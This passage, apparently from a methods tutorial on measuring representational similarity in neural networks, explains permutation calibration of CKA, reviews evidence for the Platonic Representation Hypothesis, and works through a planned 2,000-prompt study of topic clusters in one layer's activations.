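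An intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity score for claims about how a network works. Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's added vector reached the next layer, from none to twice the normal amount. As the amount increased, the next layer opposed the vector more strongly, almost linearly. The negative cosines therefore reflect a direct response to the previous layer, which the mismatched-token baseline could not have established.

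### Permutation calibration for comparisons between networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shuffles the inputs of one network to find out how high a score such as CKA would be by chance.

1. Compute the score s between X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, which pairs each input with the wrong activations, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
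4. Report the calibrated score max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Permutation calibration changes a CKA of 0.80 to 0.79 if the threshold is 0.05, but to only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.76. Shuffling rows leaves each network's covariance unchanged, so the threshold computed from shuffled data accounts for layer width and any correction already applied. It has to be recomputed whenever the correction changes. Unlike debiased CKA, permutation calibration also works with other similarity scores.

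Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each produce 1,024 scores, so deeper networks can look more similar by chance. For each shuffle, the paper applies the same reordering to all layers and records the highest score. It then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still leaves an upward bias.

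The paper uses this method to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks develop more similar representations as they become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. It compares 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language models' performance ranking.

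| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbors | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Chance agreement hardly affects the neighbor overlap, whose expected value for unrelated data is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of width. The paper concludes that neighbor overlap between models increases with their capability, but that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears.

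The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are weaker than before but not zero. Calibration also doesn't change CKA's weighting by squared variance. The language vectors were averages over all tokens, so a few extreme tokens may have dominated CKA both before and after calibration. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the original CKA trend was inflated than that overall geometry does not converge.

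*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global similarity is misleading. Neighbor overlap compares only which inputs are close, whereas CKA also depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore uses a global measure that does not compare numerical values. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. After calibration, the share of links shared by two models generally rose with capability, much as neighbor overlap did.

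This is weaker evidence for global convergence than it seems. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. At most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbor links. Some of the agreement between trees is therefore the same local agreement that the earlier paper found.

You and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the lengths of the shared links. They gave each link a weight of exp(−|log a − log b|/t), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling and t sets the tolerance. Alignment weakened and its trend flattened as t fell from 1 to 0.01 and 0.0001. But the tests at small t are demanding, since a 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at t = 1 and 0.00007 at t = 0.01. The results show that the models do not agree closely on distances,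 though they may still agree approximately.

The best-supported claim is that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but even this depends on the choice of inputs. Xiong and colleagues point out that an empirical zero point does not correct for a biased sample of inputs or neurons.

### A planned study with 2,000 prompts

Suppose an analyst plans to record one layer of width 4,096 for 1,000 prompts about law and 1,000 about medicine, to find out whether the topics form clusters. Whitening with the covariance of these prompts and no regularization can't answer this. Because there are fewer prompts than dimensions, every pair would normally have a cosine of −1/1,999, or about −0.0005, regardless of the prompts' content.

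The analyst sets aside 500 prompts per topic as reference data and evaluates the other 1,000. The invented values below are average contributions to a vector's squared length and help with planning.

| Part of the activation | Contribution to squared length |
|---|---|
| Offset shared by all prompts | 300 |
| Prompt length, with half the prompts long and half short | 60 |
| Topic direction | 4 |
| All other directions, evenly spread | 36 |

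The two topics have means of −1.6 and 1.6 along the topic direction, each with a standard deviation of 1.2. Length and topic are unrelated. The next table gives approximate average cosines, assuming the topic direction is spread evenly over the coordinates.

| Treatment | Same topic | Different topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.013 |
| Centering | 0.026 | −0.026 | 0.051 |
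| Standardization, prompt length in one coordinate | 0.064 | −0.064 | 0.128 |
| Standardization, prompt length spread over all coordinates | 0.026 | −0.026 | 0.051 |
| First component removed (prompt length) | 0.064 | −0.064 | 0.128 |
| First two components removed (prompt length and topic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whitening with shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 | 0.0004 |

Centering quadruples the difference but does not strengthen the evidence. With shuffled labels, the difference would exceed 0.0009 in 5% of cases for raw cosines and 0.0034 for centered ones. The real difference is about 15 times its 5% threshold in both cases. Raw cosines with a shuffled baseline are therefore enough to test whether the topics differ on average.

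Removing prompt length is useful if the analyst also wants to compare individual prompts, because length raises or lowers every centered cosine by 0.6. Choosing prompts of equal length would make this correction unnecessary. The d/100 rule would remove topic as well as length.

Whitening with shrinkage is a poor choice here, even if the covariance is known exactly, because it gives topic about the same weight as thousands of other directions. It can help when researchers have measured the noise directly. In fMRI data from 17 people, Nili and colleagues found that noise whitening with shrinkage almost tripled the power to detect differences between stimuli.

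None of the differences in the table proves that the topics form clusters. The prompts might lie on a continuum from law to medicine that the labels cut in half. If a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 is divided at its center, the halves have means of −1.6 and 1.6 and standard deviations of 1.2, the same values as above, so the average cosines would be practically identical. Nili and colleagues also note that two groups can be linearly separable without forming clusters.

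Fewer prompts would lie near the midpoint of the topic axis if they formed two clusters than if they formed a continuum. The analyst finds this axis from the reference prompts after removing the effect of prompt length, then projects the evaluation prompts onto it. With two clusters, about 140 of the 1,000 prompts would fall within 0.5 of the midpoint. With a continuum, about 197 would, the same as for synthetic data with matched covariance. The sampling error is about 12 prompts, so the study is large enough to tell the two cases apart.

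The analyst could commit to calling the topics clusters only if all of these conditions hold:

- The difference between same-topic and different-topic cosines is larger than in all 999 shuffles of whole templates.
- Fewer evaluation prompts lie near the midpoint than in at least 95% of the matched-covariance datasets.
- Both results hold after swapping the reference and evaluation prompts, and again with prompts from new templates.

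If an untrained copy of the network also meets these conditions, the clusters are real but may reflect only the words that prompts on the same topic share. Testing whether the network uses the topic direction requires an intervention, such as shifting a law prompt's activations toward medicine and checking whether the output changes.

The published study should report:

- the model, layer and token positions, and whether the analyst averaged over tokens
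- the number and source of the prompts, including templates and lengths
- the score, with its values before and after each correction
- the reference data, and the values of D, α and any added constant
- what each removed component encodes
- the distribution of scores for shuffled labels, matched-covariance data and the untrained network
- all settings tried, including those that changed the conclusion
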